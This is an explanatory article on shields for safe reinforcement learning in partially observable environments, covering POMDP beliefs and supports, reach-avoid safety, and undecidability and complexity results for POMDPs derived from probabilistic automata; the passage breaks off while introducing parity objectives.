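# Shields for partially observable environments: safe actions from POMDPs and the limits set by undecidability

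## What are partial observability, a belief and a shield?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour actions that have earned more. Some actions, such as flying a delivery drone into a building, are too harmful to learn about by trying them. A shield is a component that blocks such actions, both during and after learning. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment, and the agent chooses freely among the remaining actions.

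Shielding is simplest when the agent can see everything that matters about its situation. Often it cannot, because a sensor misreads or two corridors look the same. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. No algorithm can find the best behaviour for every POMDP, but algorithms can answer the easier question of whether an agent can avoid disaster with certainty. Shields for partially observable environments rely on this.

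### From Markov decision processes to POMDPs

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always knows the current state of its environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
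- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP it can be a plain table with one action per state. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted reward,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at any given step.

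A POMDP keeps these four parts, but the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The POMDP adds a finite set Z of observations, a function O(s′, a, z) that gives the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′, and an initial distribution I over the states.

A policy for a POMDP therefore has to work from the history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. As Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) state in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, the policy must treat two runs alike if they produce the same observations and actions, even if their hidden states differ. A policy that looked only at the latest observation would be simpler, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it would make a robot in an office building do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

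### The belief, and a tiger behind one of two doors

Histories grow without limit, so it helps to compress them. The belief b is the probability distribution over states that follows from the history, and b(s) is the probability that the environment is now in state s. When the agent takes action a and observes z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | a, b)

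The sum uses the old belief to compute how likely each state is after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The rest of the history would not improve the estimate, so a policy can work from the belief alone. The beliefs become the states of a new MDP that the agent observes fully. But even a POMDP with only two states has infinitely many beliefs, which is the first difficulty in finding optimal policies.

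Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a small problem that has become a standard test case. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1. It then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door.

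Suppose the agent starts at 50:50 and hears the tiger on the left. Listening moves nothing, so the sum in the formula just returns the old belief, and the new probability of "left" is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.970. A third gives about 0.995. A sound from the right exactly cancels one from the left.

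| Sounds heard, all from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected immediate reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one sound, listening again, which has a reward of −1, is still better than opening a door. After two sounds from the same side, it is better to open the other door. In the best long-run plan that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, the agent listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the quieter side. It finds the tiger in about three of every hundred openings. If the accuracy of listening drops from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rises from two sounds to five.

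### The belief support

After n sounds that all indicate "left", the belief in "left" is 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ), which approaches one but never reaches it. The belief support is the set of states the agent might be in, meaning those with positive probability under the belief. It contains both positions of the tiger at the start and after any number of sounds, so a shield that tolerates no risk can never let the agent open either door.

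The support has an update of its own. Given a support B, an action a and an observation z, the new support B′ contains each state s′ that passes two tests:

- T(s, a, s′) > 0 for at least one state s in B.
- O(s′, a, z) > 0.

Both tests depend only on whether a probability is positive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) relies on this. Its agent tracks the support with a partial model, which lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. A POMDP with n states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, although that is still a large number for any realistic n.

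A support can shrink, although it does not in the tiger problem. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) describes a corridor of four cells whose third cell is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. It starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and moves right. If it does not see the goal, it did not start in cell 2, so it must now be in cell 2 (having moved from cell 1) or in cell 4 (held there by the end wall). If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, the support shrinks to cell 4 alone.

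In the 1998 version of the corridor, the agent moves opposite to the intended direction one time in ten. After the same two moves, the probability of cell 4 is 0.736, but cells 1 and 2 keep 0.100 and 0.164, so the support has lost no cells. Small error rates can keep a support large even when they hardly change the belief, and a shield that works from supports has to allow for every state in them.

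### What counts as safe

Discounted reward measures how well an agent does on average, but shields enforce safety requirements of a different form. Carr and colleagues, like Junges and colleagues before them, use reach-avoid specifications, which name a set of goal states and a set of bad states. A policy meets the specification from a given belief if it enters a bad state with probability zero and reaches a goal state with probability one. An avoid-only specification drops the goal, so an agent can satisfy it by staying in one safe place forever, even if it never reaches a goal state.

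"With probability one", or almost surely, is slightly weaker than "in every conceivable run". An agent in the unreliable corridor could slip backwards at every attempt and never arrive, but the probability of an endless run of slips is zero, so a policy that keeps heading for the goal still reaches it almost surely. The avoid part allows no such exceptions. If a bad state can be reached in a finite number of steps, the probability of reaching it is positive, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision violates the requirement.

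### Shields when the agent sees the state

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attached a shield to designs too complex to verify in full. The shield monitored the inputs and outputs and corrected an output only when the design was about to break one of a few critical rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017; published at AAAI 2018) applied the idea to learning agents, assuming that the agent observes the state.

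An algorithm constructs the shield before any learning begins, using a safety rule and a coarse model that covers everything the environment might do. It turns these into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses the outcomes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to solve such a game by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which every available action might lead into the set, until no new state qualifies. In any state that remains outside the set, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside, whatever the environment does. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

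Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out per second at all times. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is not in immediate danger, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The agent's task is to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need this information.

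At run time, a shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, now usually called a pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pre-shields fit easily with action masking, a technique in which the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that support it. Both kinds of shield work from the agent's first random move, regardless of how much it has learned. However, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model omits. Software for building shields has become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, a library for the widely used Gymnasium interface. TempestPy enumerates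 every state of the model, so it handles only small state spaces.

A penalty in the reward is a weaker safeguard than a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still accept a collision with a reward of −100 if it expects to gain more reward elsewhere. A cost constraint measures harm separately from reward, but the common form described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits only the expected total harm. As a result, in a small example from *ProSh* (2025), half the time the best policy permitted by the constraint takes an action that a classic shield would block.

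### States that look alike

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues requires knowing the state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield under perfect perception as a map from states to sets of allowed actions. An agent with imperfect perception may not know which state to look up, so its shield has to map histories to sets of actions instead. Carr and colleagues summarize the history by its belief support. Their shield assigns a set of actions to each support, and it allows an action only if every support that could come next is one from which some policy can still meet the specification.

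Junges and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small maze borrowed from earlier work. Five cells form a row along the top, and a passage two cells long runs south from the first, third and fifth. The bottom cell of the middle passage is the goal, and the bottom cells of the outer two are bad states. The agent observes only the directions in which it can move, so the upper cells of all three passages look identical, open to the north and south. In one of these cells, the agent can't tell from this observation alone whether moving south leads to the goal or to a bad state.

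Suppose the agent starts in one of these three cells without knowing which. A shield must block the move south, even though it is the right move from one of them. North is safe from all three, and a single step north reveals where the agent is, because one of the cells above opens to the east, one to the west and one both ways. The agent can then walk to the middle passage and turn south. On the way it enters a cell that may look exactly like the one where it started, but this time the shield must let it continue south.

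## Why can no algorithm find optimal policies for every POMDP?

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that some basic questions about POMDPs are undecidable, including whether any policy succeeds with more than a given probability.

Proofs by reduction rewrite every instance of a problem known to be undecidable as a POMDP, so an algorithm that found optimal policies for every POMDP would solve that problem too. One such proof reduces the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching words, to a problem about probabilistic automata, and then reduces that to POMDPs with only one observation.

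### The Post Correspondence Problem

An instance of the Post Correspondence Problem (PCP) is a list of word pairs (v₁, w₁), …, (vₖ, wₖ). The question is whether some nonempty sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same string when we join the first words as when we join the second words. For example, the instance with pairs (ab, a) and (b, bb) has a solution, because using the first pair and then the second gives ab·b = abb and a·bb = abb. The opposite order gives bab and bba, which differ.

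A program can try all sequences in order of length, and it will find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop. This is because one can design the pairs so that any solution must encode a complete run of a given computer program. A solution then exists exactly when that program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

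The Post correspondence problem is undecidable even for lists of five word pairs, according to a 2015 theorem by Turlough Neary. Rote (2024) relies on this theorem in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. Rote also found and repaired an error in Neary's proof.

### Automata that flip coins

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has a finite set of states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter σ has a matrix M_σ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The automaton starts in a random state drawn from a distribution π, and some of its states are accepting. If f is the column vector with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the automaton accepts the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ with probability

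π M_σ₁ M_σ₂ … M_σₘ f.

The PFA emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a fixed number λ, the cutpoint. Computing this probability for one word is routine, but the problem is difficult because there are infinitely many words.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved the problem undecidable in 1969. In an earlier survey, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024), Rote notes that the literature almost always credits the result to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 textbook reproduced Nasu and Honda's proof. Volker Claus gave a second proof in 1981, using products of integer matrices, and Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a third, unrelated proof in 1989. Rote's proof refines Claus's method.

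### How matrices can compare words

The first step is to turn words into numbers. Rote writes the letter a as the digits 11 and b as 12, and reads each word as a decimal fraction. The word ab becomes 1112, with the value 0.1112. Write 0.v for the value of a word v and |v| for its number of digits. Joining two words then takes only multiplication and addition:

0.v₁v₂ = 0.v₁ + 10^(−|v₁|) · 0.v₂.

For example, 0.11 + 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.1112. Matrix multiplication can do this calculation. If the 2 × 2 matrix for v has rows (1, 0) and (0.v, 10^(−|v|)), then the product of the matrices for v₁ and v₂ is the matrix for v₁v₂.

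To handle a pair of words, Rote uses a 6 × 6 matrix A(v, w) with the same property:

A(v₁, w₁) · A(v₂, w₂) = A(v₁v₂, w₁w₂).

If each letter of the automaton stands for one word pair, multiplying the matrices along a sequence of letters produces the matrix of the two joined words. It remains to test whether those words are equal. In the basic form of the matrix, the first column holds 1, 0.v, (0.v)², 0.w, (0.w)² and 0.v · 0.w. A suitable start vector combines these entries into

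−(0.v)² − (0.w)² + 2 · 0.v · 0.w = −(0.v − 0.w)².

This is zero when the words are equal and negative otherwise. The emptiness problem needs a value strictly above the cutpoint, so Rote adjusts the matrix and the start vector to add a tiny positive bonus:

E(v, w) = −(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99.

The bonus must be small enough that unequal words still come out negative.

| v | w | (0.v − 0.w)² | Bonus | E(v, w) |
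|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.00000101 | +0.00000101 |
| 11 | 12 | 0.00010000 | 0.00000101 | −0.00009899 |
| 11 | 1111 | 0.00000121 | 0.00000101 | −0.00000020 |

The last row is the tightest case, in which one word is the beginning of the other. The two values differ by at least 0.11 × 10^(−|v|), and the square of this, 0.0121 × 10^(−2|v|), is slightly larger than the bonus of about 0.0101 × 10^(−2|v|). If the words differ at some letter that both have, their values differ by more than 0.5 × 10^(−|v|), and the square of this is far larger than the bonus. So E is positive exactly when v = w.

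The two-digit code matters because, with single digits 1 and 2 for the letters, the unequal words 1 and 11 would give −0.0001 + 0.000101, which is positive, so the test would produce a false match.

### From numbers to probabilities

The matrices A(v, w) are not yet those of a PFA. A transition matrix has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1, while the start vector must be a probability distribution. Rote gets there in four steps:

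1. A change of coordinates makes every column of every matrix sum to 1 and the entries of the start vector sum to 0. The value of E stays the same.
2. A seventh row and column make every row sum to 1 as well. Some entries are now negative, though none is below −5.
3. Each resulting matrix C gives way to D = 0.99 J + 0.01 C, where J is the 7 × 7 matrix with every entry equal to 1/7. All entries of D are positive. When one multiplies out a product of m such matrices, every term containing J vanishes, because the start vector sums to 0. What remains is 0.01ᵐ · E.
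4. Adding 2 to each entry of the start vector and dividing by 14 turns it into a probability distribution. The added constant contributes exactly 1/7 to the result, whatever the word.

The acceptance probability of a sequence of m word pairs is therefore

1/7 + 0.01ᵐ · E(v, w)/14,

where v and w are the two joined words. It exceeds 1/7 exactly when v = w, that is, when the sequence solves the PCP. For the example with (ab, a) and (b, bb), the solution abb has six digits in Rote's code, and the automaton accepts the two-letter word for it with a probability that exceeds 1/7 by about 7 × 10⁻²⁰.

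The empty sequence produces two equal words but doesn't count as a solution, so the reduction has to exclude it. Rote starts from PCP instances in which every solution begins with one particular pair that occurs nowhere else. Multiplying that pair's matrix into the starting distribution forces the pair to come first, which excludes the empty sequence and leaves the automaton with one letter fewer. An algorithm for PFA emptiness would therefore decide the PCP, so no such algorithm exists.

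### From an automaton to a POMDP

A PFA can be turned into a POMDP by keeping its states and starting distribution, treating each letter as an action, and giving every state the same observation. The construction also adds a goal state, a sink state that the agent can never leave, and an action called stop, which leads from an accepting state to the goal and from any other state to the sink.

Since every observation is the same, the agent's history gives it no information beyond its own past actions. A policy that doesn't randomise is therefore a fixed plan, either a finite word followed by stop or an endless string of letters. A plan that stops after the word u reaches the goal with the probability that the automaton accepts u, while a plan that never stops reaches it with probability zero. A randomised policy's success probability is an average over such plans, so if it exceeds the cutpoint,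 the success probability of at least one plan does too.

Hence the maximal probability of reaching the goal exceeds the cutpoint exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above the cutpoint. Here "maximal" means the least upper bound, since there may be no best policy. No algorithm can compute this bound for every POMDP, because comparing it with the cutpoint would decide PFA emptiness.

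In this POMDP the agent can calculate its exact belief after every action, but it is undecidable whether some sequence of future actions, of any length, would lead to a belief that puts enough probability on the accepting states.

The formula for the acceptance probability also shows why no algorithm can find optimal policies for every POMDP. If the PCP instance has no solution, E is negative for every sequence, but the factor 0.01ᵐ shrinks as the sequence grows. The acceptance probability therefore approaches 1/7 with longer words but never reaches it, so every policy has a better one and none is optimal. If there is a solution, some finite word exceeds 1/7, and since the excess also shrinks with length, some word has the highest probability. An optimal policy therefore exists exactly when the PCP instance has a solution. An algorithm that returned an optimal policy, or reported that there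 was none, would decide the PCP, which is undecidable.

### Discounting, averages and avoidance

Madani and colleagues proved the corresponding questions undecidable for total reward with and without discounting, for long-run average reward, and for state avoidance, in which the agent tries to keep out of certain states, as well as for reaching a goal. The results for undiscounted total reward and average reward follow directly from the goal-reaching problem. A single reward of 1 on entering the goal makes the expected total reward equal to the probability of getting there, and a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal makes the expected average reward equal to that probability.

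Discounting looks as if it might help, because it makes the distant future almost worthless. A long word that reaches the goal reliably could earn less than a short word that rarely does. The remedy is to choose rewards whose expected value has the right sign. Let stopping in an accepting state of Rote's automaton earn 6/7, stopping in any other state earn −1/7, and everything else earn 0. If the automaton accepts a word u of m letters with probability p, then reading u and stopping has the expected discounted reward

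γᵐ · (p − 1/7).

The discount shrinks this number but doesn't change its sign. Some policy earns more than zero exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above 1/7, and whether such a word exists is undecidable.

Madani and colleagues used a leaky probabilistic finite automaton (PFA). *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a leaky PFA as one that ends its run with a fixed probability at each step, which matches the interpretation of 1 − γ as the probability that a run ends at each step.

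A leak also gives a short proof for state avoidance. Without one, the agent could avoid the bad state forever by never stopping. So let each letter end the run with probability 1 − γ, and let a run that ends this way go to a safe state with probability 1/7 and to the bad state with probability 6/7. Stopping leads to the safe state from accepting states and to the bad state from all others. After a word of m letters followed by stop, the probability of being safe is

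(1 − γᵐ) · 1/7 + γᵐ · p.

This exceeds 1/7 exactly when p exceeds 1/7. An agent that never stops is safe with probability 1/7. So no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether the agent can keep its risk of ever entering a bad state below 6/7.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) extends the list of undecidable problems to robust POMDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Comparing a value with a threshold is undecidable there for total reward over an infinite horizon and for long-run average reward, under all four risk measures the paper considers. With discounting, the problem is undecidable for the expected value and for conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, but it is still open for mean-variance and entropic risk.

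### The gap between one third and two thirds

No algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching a goal for every POMDP, so the barrier remains when we ignore differences of no practical importance, such as an excess of 7 × 10⁻²⁰ over 1/7. Condon and Lipton's 1989 proof produces automata whose best acceptance probability is either above 1 − ε or below ε, for arbitrarily small ε, and no algorithm can determine which.

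The proof starts from machines with two counters. Such a machine has a finite program and two whole numbers, which it can raise or lower by one and compare with zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts. The input word for the automaton is supposed to be a transcript of a halting run, with each counter value written as a row of identical letters. An automaton can check the program's steps with finite memory, but checking the counters requires comparing rows of any length.

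Coin flips make this possible, through an idea that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1981. Lipton (2009), in *the unbounded power of randomness*, explains it for an automaton that has to judge whether n = m in a word of n letters a followed by m letters b. The automaton first compares the remainders of n and m after division by 1,000, and rejects the word if they differ. Then it reads the word repeatedly, flipping a coin for every letter. In each pass, a gets a point if all its coins come up heads, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and b gets a point in the same way with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The counting stops when either letter has 100 points.

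If n = m, both letters score equally often, and one is extremely unlikely to reach 100 points while the other has none. If n and m differ but leave the same remainder, they differ by at least 1,000, and the letter with the longer row scores at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times as often, so it will almost certainly still have no points when the other reaches 100. The automaton therefore accepts if both letters have scored and rejects if only one has. It needs a fixed amount of memory, and its error rate does not depend on n. Because a PFA reads its input only once, the input has to contain many copies of the transcript.

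*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the result that follows from turning such automata into POMDPs. It is undecidable whether the maximal probability of reaching the goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even if the algorithm need not answer for values in between. An estimate guaranteed to be within 1/3 of the true value would separate values above 0.9 from values below 0.1, which is also undecidable, so no algorithm can provide one for all POMDPs. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error.

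Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found another way to produce a gap in 2010, and Rote applies a general form of it to his own small automata. It amplifies a slight advantage by repetition. Suppose the old automaton has a cutpoint of 1/2. A new automaton reads several words per round and begins each round with a biased coin:

- With probability 1/3, it enters an accepting mode. If the old automaton accepts every word in the round, the new one accepts for good.
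- With probability 2/3, it enters a rejecting mode. If the old automaton rejects every word in the round, the new one rejects for good.
- In all other cases it goes on to the next round.

If no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, a final acceptance is at most half as likely as a final rejection, so the new automaton accepts any input with probability at most 1/3. If some word has an acceptance probability of 0.51, a round that repeats it 100 times is about 27 times as likely to end in acceptance as in rejection, and a round that repeats it 200 times is about 1,500 times as likely. Almost every round will end without a decision, but the input can contain as many rounds as necessary. The new automaton's acceptance probability can thus come arbitrarily close to 1.

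This gap also exists for total and average reward without discounting, since both can reproduce the probability of reaching the goal. Discounted values, however, can be approximated to any precision, and so can the probability of staying safe, as Fijalkow and colleagues note. In the two constructions with discounts and leaks, the factor γᵐ shrinks the advantage of a long word, and any gap along with it. Madani and colleagues' 1999 statement that their results also apply to "corresponding approximation problems" therefore does not hold for every criterion they list.

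An approximation of the best discounted reward still may not be enough to decide whether the reward exceeds a threshold, such as zero. If the reward is positive, a precise enough estimate will show it. If it is exactly zero, every estimate leaves a small interval around zero, so the algorithm can never rule out a tiny positive value.

### How small the hard cases are

Undecidability would matter less if it required enormous models. Rote's results show that it arises in very small ones:

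| States | Input symbols | What varies from one instance to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Transition probabilities and starting distribution |
| 7 | 6 | Starting distribution only |
| 18 | 2 | Transition probabilities and starting distribution |
| 28 | 2 | Starting distribution only |
| 6 | 5 | Output values only |

In the last row, each state has an output value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The second row is the most striking because the automaton stays fixed except for its seven starting probabilities. Rote builds it from seven word pairs in which only one word varies. That word belongs to the pair that must come first, so that pair's matrix is absorbed into the starting distribution and six fixed matrices remain. (Rote's abstract gives five symbols for this automaton, but the theorem and its proof use six.)

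The corresponding POMDP has nine states, seven actions and one observation. Even for this one fixed model, no algorithm can take an initial distribution and always correctly answer whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 1/7. The version with a wide gap is also small, with 15 states and six symbols, but its transition probabilities vary from one instance to the next.

These sizes are much smaller than earlier ones. For two input symbols and a fixed automaton, Rote's survey from earlier in 2024 needed 572 states, while the newer proof needs 28. Claus showed in 1981 that PFA emptiness is decidable for automata with two states. Rote could not prove undecidability for fewer than six states. He expects that doing so would take a completely different approach, because six dimensions seem to be the minimum for joining word pairs and testing them for equality with a quadratic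 expression.

### What undecidability does not rule out

An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every input. It leaves open how many inputs are hard, and people often solve particular POMDPs. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run plan for the tiger problem. A program can also search for good policies in any POMDP and prove that the ones it finds exceed a threshold, but it can't always prove that no policy does.

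A problem can be decidable even if it has infinitely many possible beliefs. A PFA with two states can pass through infinitely many beliefs, but Claus's algorithm decides whether it accepts any word with probability above the cutpoint. The version of the tiger problem in which opening a door ends the game also has infinitely many possible beliefs, but the agent can make its chance of finding the prize as close to one as it likes by listening for long enough. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that the value can be approximated for a class of POMDPs that includes this one.

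The search for a policy also becomes decidable when it is limited to policies without memory. A deterministic policy that depends only on the latest observation is a finite table, so there are finitely many to compare. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) classifies the search for a good enough stationary policy, under discounted or average reward, as NP-complete, so it is probably slow for large models. In the POMDPs built from automata, though, such a policy would have to repeat a single action forever, which makes it useless for spelling out a word.

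Decidability also depends on the required probability. In the nine-state POMDP, whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 1/7 is undecidable, but it clearly cannot reach the goal with probability one from any starting distribution. Every transition probability in Rote's automaton is positive, so all seven of its states remain possible after any word, and stopping always carries some chance of ending in the sink.

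## Which questions about a POMDP can still be answered?

An undecidable question about POMDPs can become decidable if we require probability one instead of a probability above 1/7, or if we set a deadline. Sometimes asking for an estimate instead of a comparison with an exact threshold is enough.

The table below lists the main cases for a POMDP with n states, when the policy may use unlimited memory. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to have none, though this is unproven.

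| Question | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent earn a given total reward before a deadline? | PSPACE-complete | There are finitely many histories, and a program can search them one branch at a time |
| What is the best discounted reward, to a chosen precision? | Computable | Rewards after step N shrink with γᴺ |
| Does the best discounted reward exceed an exact threshold? | Undecidable | Discounting shrinks the advantage of a long word but keeps its sign |
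| Can the agent meet a reach-avoid specification? | EXPTIME-complete | Only the belief support matters, and there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports |
| Can the agent reach the goal with probability as close to one as it likes? | Undecidable | Repetition can amplify a tiny advantage without limit |
| What is the best probability of reaching the goal, to a chosen precision? | Not computable | Longer preparation may always help |
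| Can the agent avoid the bad states with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | Again, only the support matters |
| What is the best probability of avoiding the bad states, to a chosen precision? | Computable | Unless a belief is nearly safe, no policy can put off the danger forever |
| Does the best probability of avoiding the bad states exceed an exact threshold? | Undecidable | A leaky automaton can encode the Post correspondence problem |
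| What is the best long-run average reward, to a chosen precision? | Not computable | A reward of 1 per step in the goal makes the average equal to the probability of reaching it |

### Deadlines and discounts

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the result about deadlines in 1987. It holds even when the deadline is at most the number of states. Searching one branch at a time saves memory but not time, because the number of branches grows exponentially with the deadline. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, each step can multiply the number of branches by six.

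Discounting limits how much later rewards can matter. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything the agent earns after the first N steps is worth at most γᴺ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the best plan for 66 steps is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, the same precision takes 917 steps. The difficulty is scale, since brute force is hopeless at such depths. Fijalkow and colleagues mention heuristic search value iteration, a practical method that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and relies on the discount to guarantee that it can narrow the gap between them as far as the user wants.

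Latha and colleagues show that discounted values can also be approximated in robust POMDPs. A search can again confirm that the value exceeds a threshold, but it can't always confirm that it doesn't.

### Certainty and near-certainty

We can reduce a reach-avoid specification to reaching the goal. If we change the model so that the agent can never leave a bad state, any policy that reaches the goal with probability one has zero probability of entering a bad state first. The decision problem for a reach-avoid shield is therefore almost-sure reachability, which *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists as EXPTIME-complete.

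An algorithm can build a finite MDP whose states are the belief supports and solve it in time polynomial in its size. But the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of POMDP states. A POMDP with 20 states has about a million supports, and one with 50 states has about 10¹⁵. EXPTIME-completeness means that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time on every input, although many inputs may be much easier.

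In the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes but never reach it. An algorithm can always establish that certainty is out of reach, but for general POMDPs, no algorithm can decide whether the agent can get arbitrarily close.

### Three statements about safety

It is easy to confuse three facts about the avoid-only specification:

- An algorithm can decide whether some policy avoids the bad states with probability one.
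- An algorithm can compute the best probability of avoiding them to any precision.
- No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether that probability exceeds an exact threshold.

A designer can thus learn that the lowest achievable risk lies between 2.99% and 3.01%, but may never learn whether it is below 3%.

*Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the approximation algorithm. The algorithm explores the possible beliefs step by step and keeps two bounds on the lowest achievable risk. The lower bound counts only the runs that have already entered a bad state, while the upper bound also counts every run that might still do so. If few runs of this second kind remain, the bounds are close together.

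Some runs can stay open forever, though. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, the agent has only one action. It is either in a harmless state that it will never leave or in a risky state from which it may fall into the bad state. After n uneventful steps, the probability that the agent is in the harmless state is (3ⁿ − 1)/(3ⁿ + 1), which is about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.93 after one, two and three steps. This probability never reaches one, so the risky state stays in the support and the run never counts as safe.

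The solution is to accept beliefs that are nearly safe. The algorithm first finds all supports from which some policy has zero risk. It then treats a run as safe once the belief assigns a total probability of at least 1 − ε to the states of one such support, where ε is a given tolerance. This underestimates the risk by at most ε. With ε = 1/8, the run in the example counts as safe after the third uneventful step, because that probability is then 0.93, which is above 7/8.

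If a belief is not nearly safe, every policy risks entering a bad state. After we discard every state with probability below ε/n, the remaining states still have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, so they can't form a zero-risk support. From any set that isn't a zero-risk support, every policy has at least some fixed chance of entering a bad state within 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. A run faces this chance repeatedly until it enters a bad state or its belief becomes nearly safe. Almost every run therefore eventually does one or the other, and the two bounds converge.

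The proof guarantees convergence, but not that it is fast. With five states, a tolerance of 0.05 and no transition probability below 0.01, the fixed chance it provides is about 10⁻¹²⁸.

This argument fails for reaching a goal because the agent may gain by waiting. In the POMDPs built from automata, the outcome stays undecided while the agent keeps reading letters, and no general method can determine whether more letters would improve its chances. Exploring to a greater depth gives tighter lower bounds on the maximum probability of reaching the goal, but no upper bounds that are guaranteed to converge to the same value.

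Safety also has no gap between certainty and near-certainty like the one in the tiger problem. If every policy risks entering a bad state, that risk has a positive minimum over all policies, so an agent that can make its risk arbitrarily small can also make it zero.

### What limiting a policy's memory changes

Some specifications concern what happens over an infinite run. A Büchi objective requires the agent to visit certain states infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to its charger. A coBüchi objective requires it to stay out of certain states from some point on. Parity objectives, which include both, assign each state a number called its priority, and a run succeeds if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

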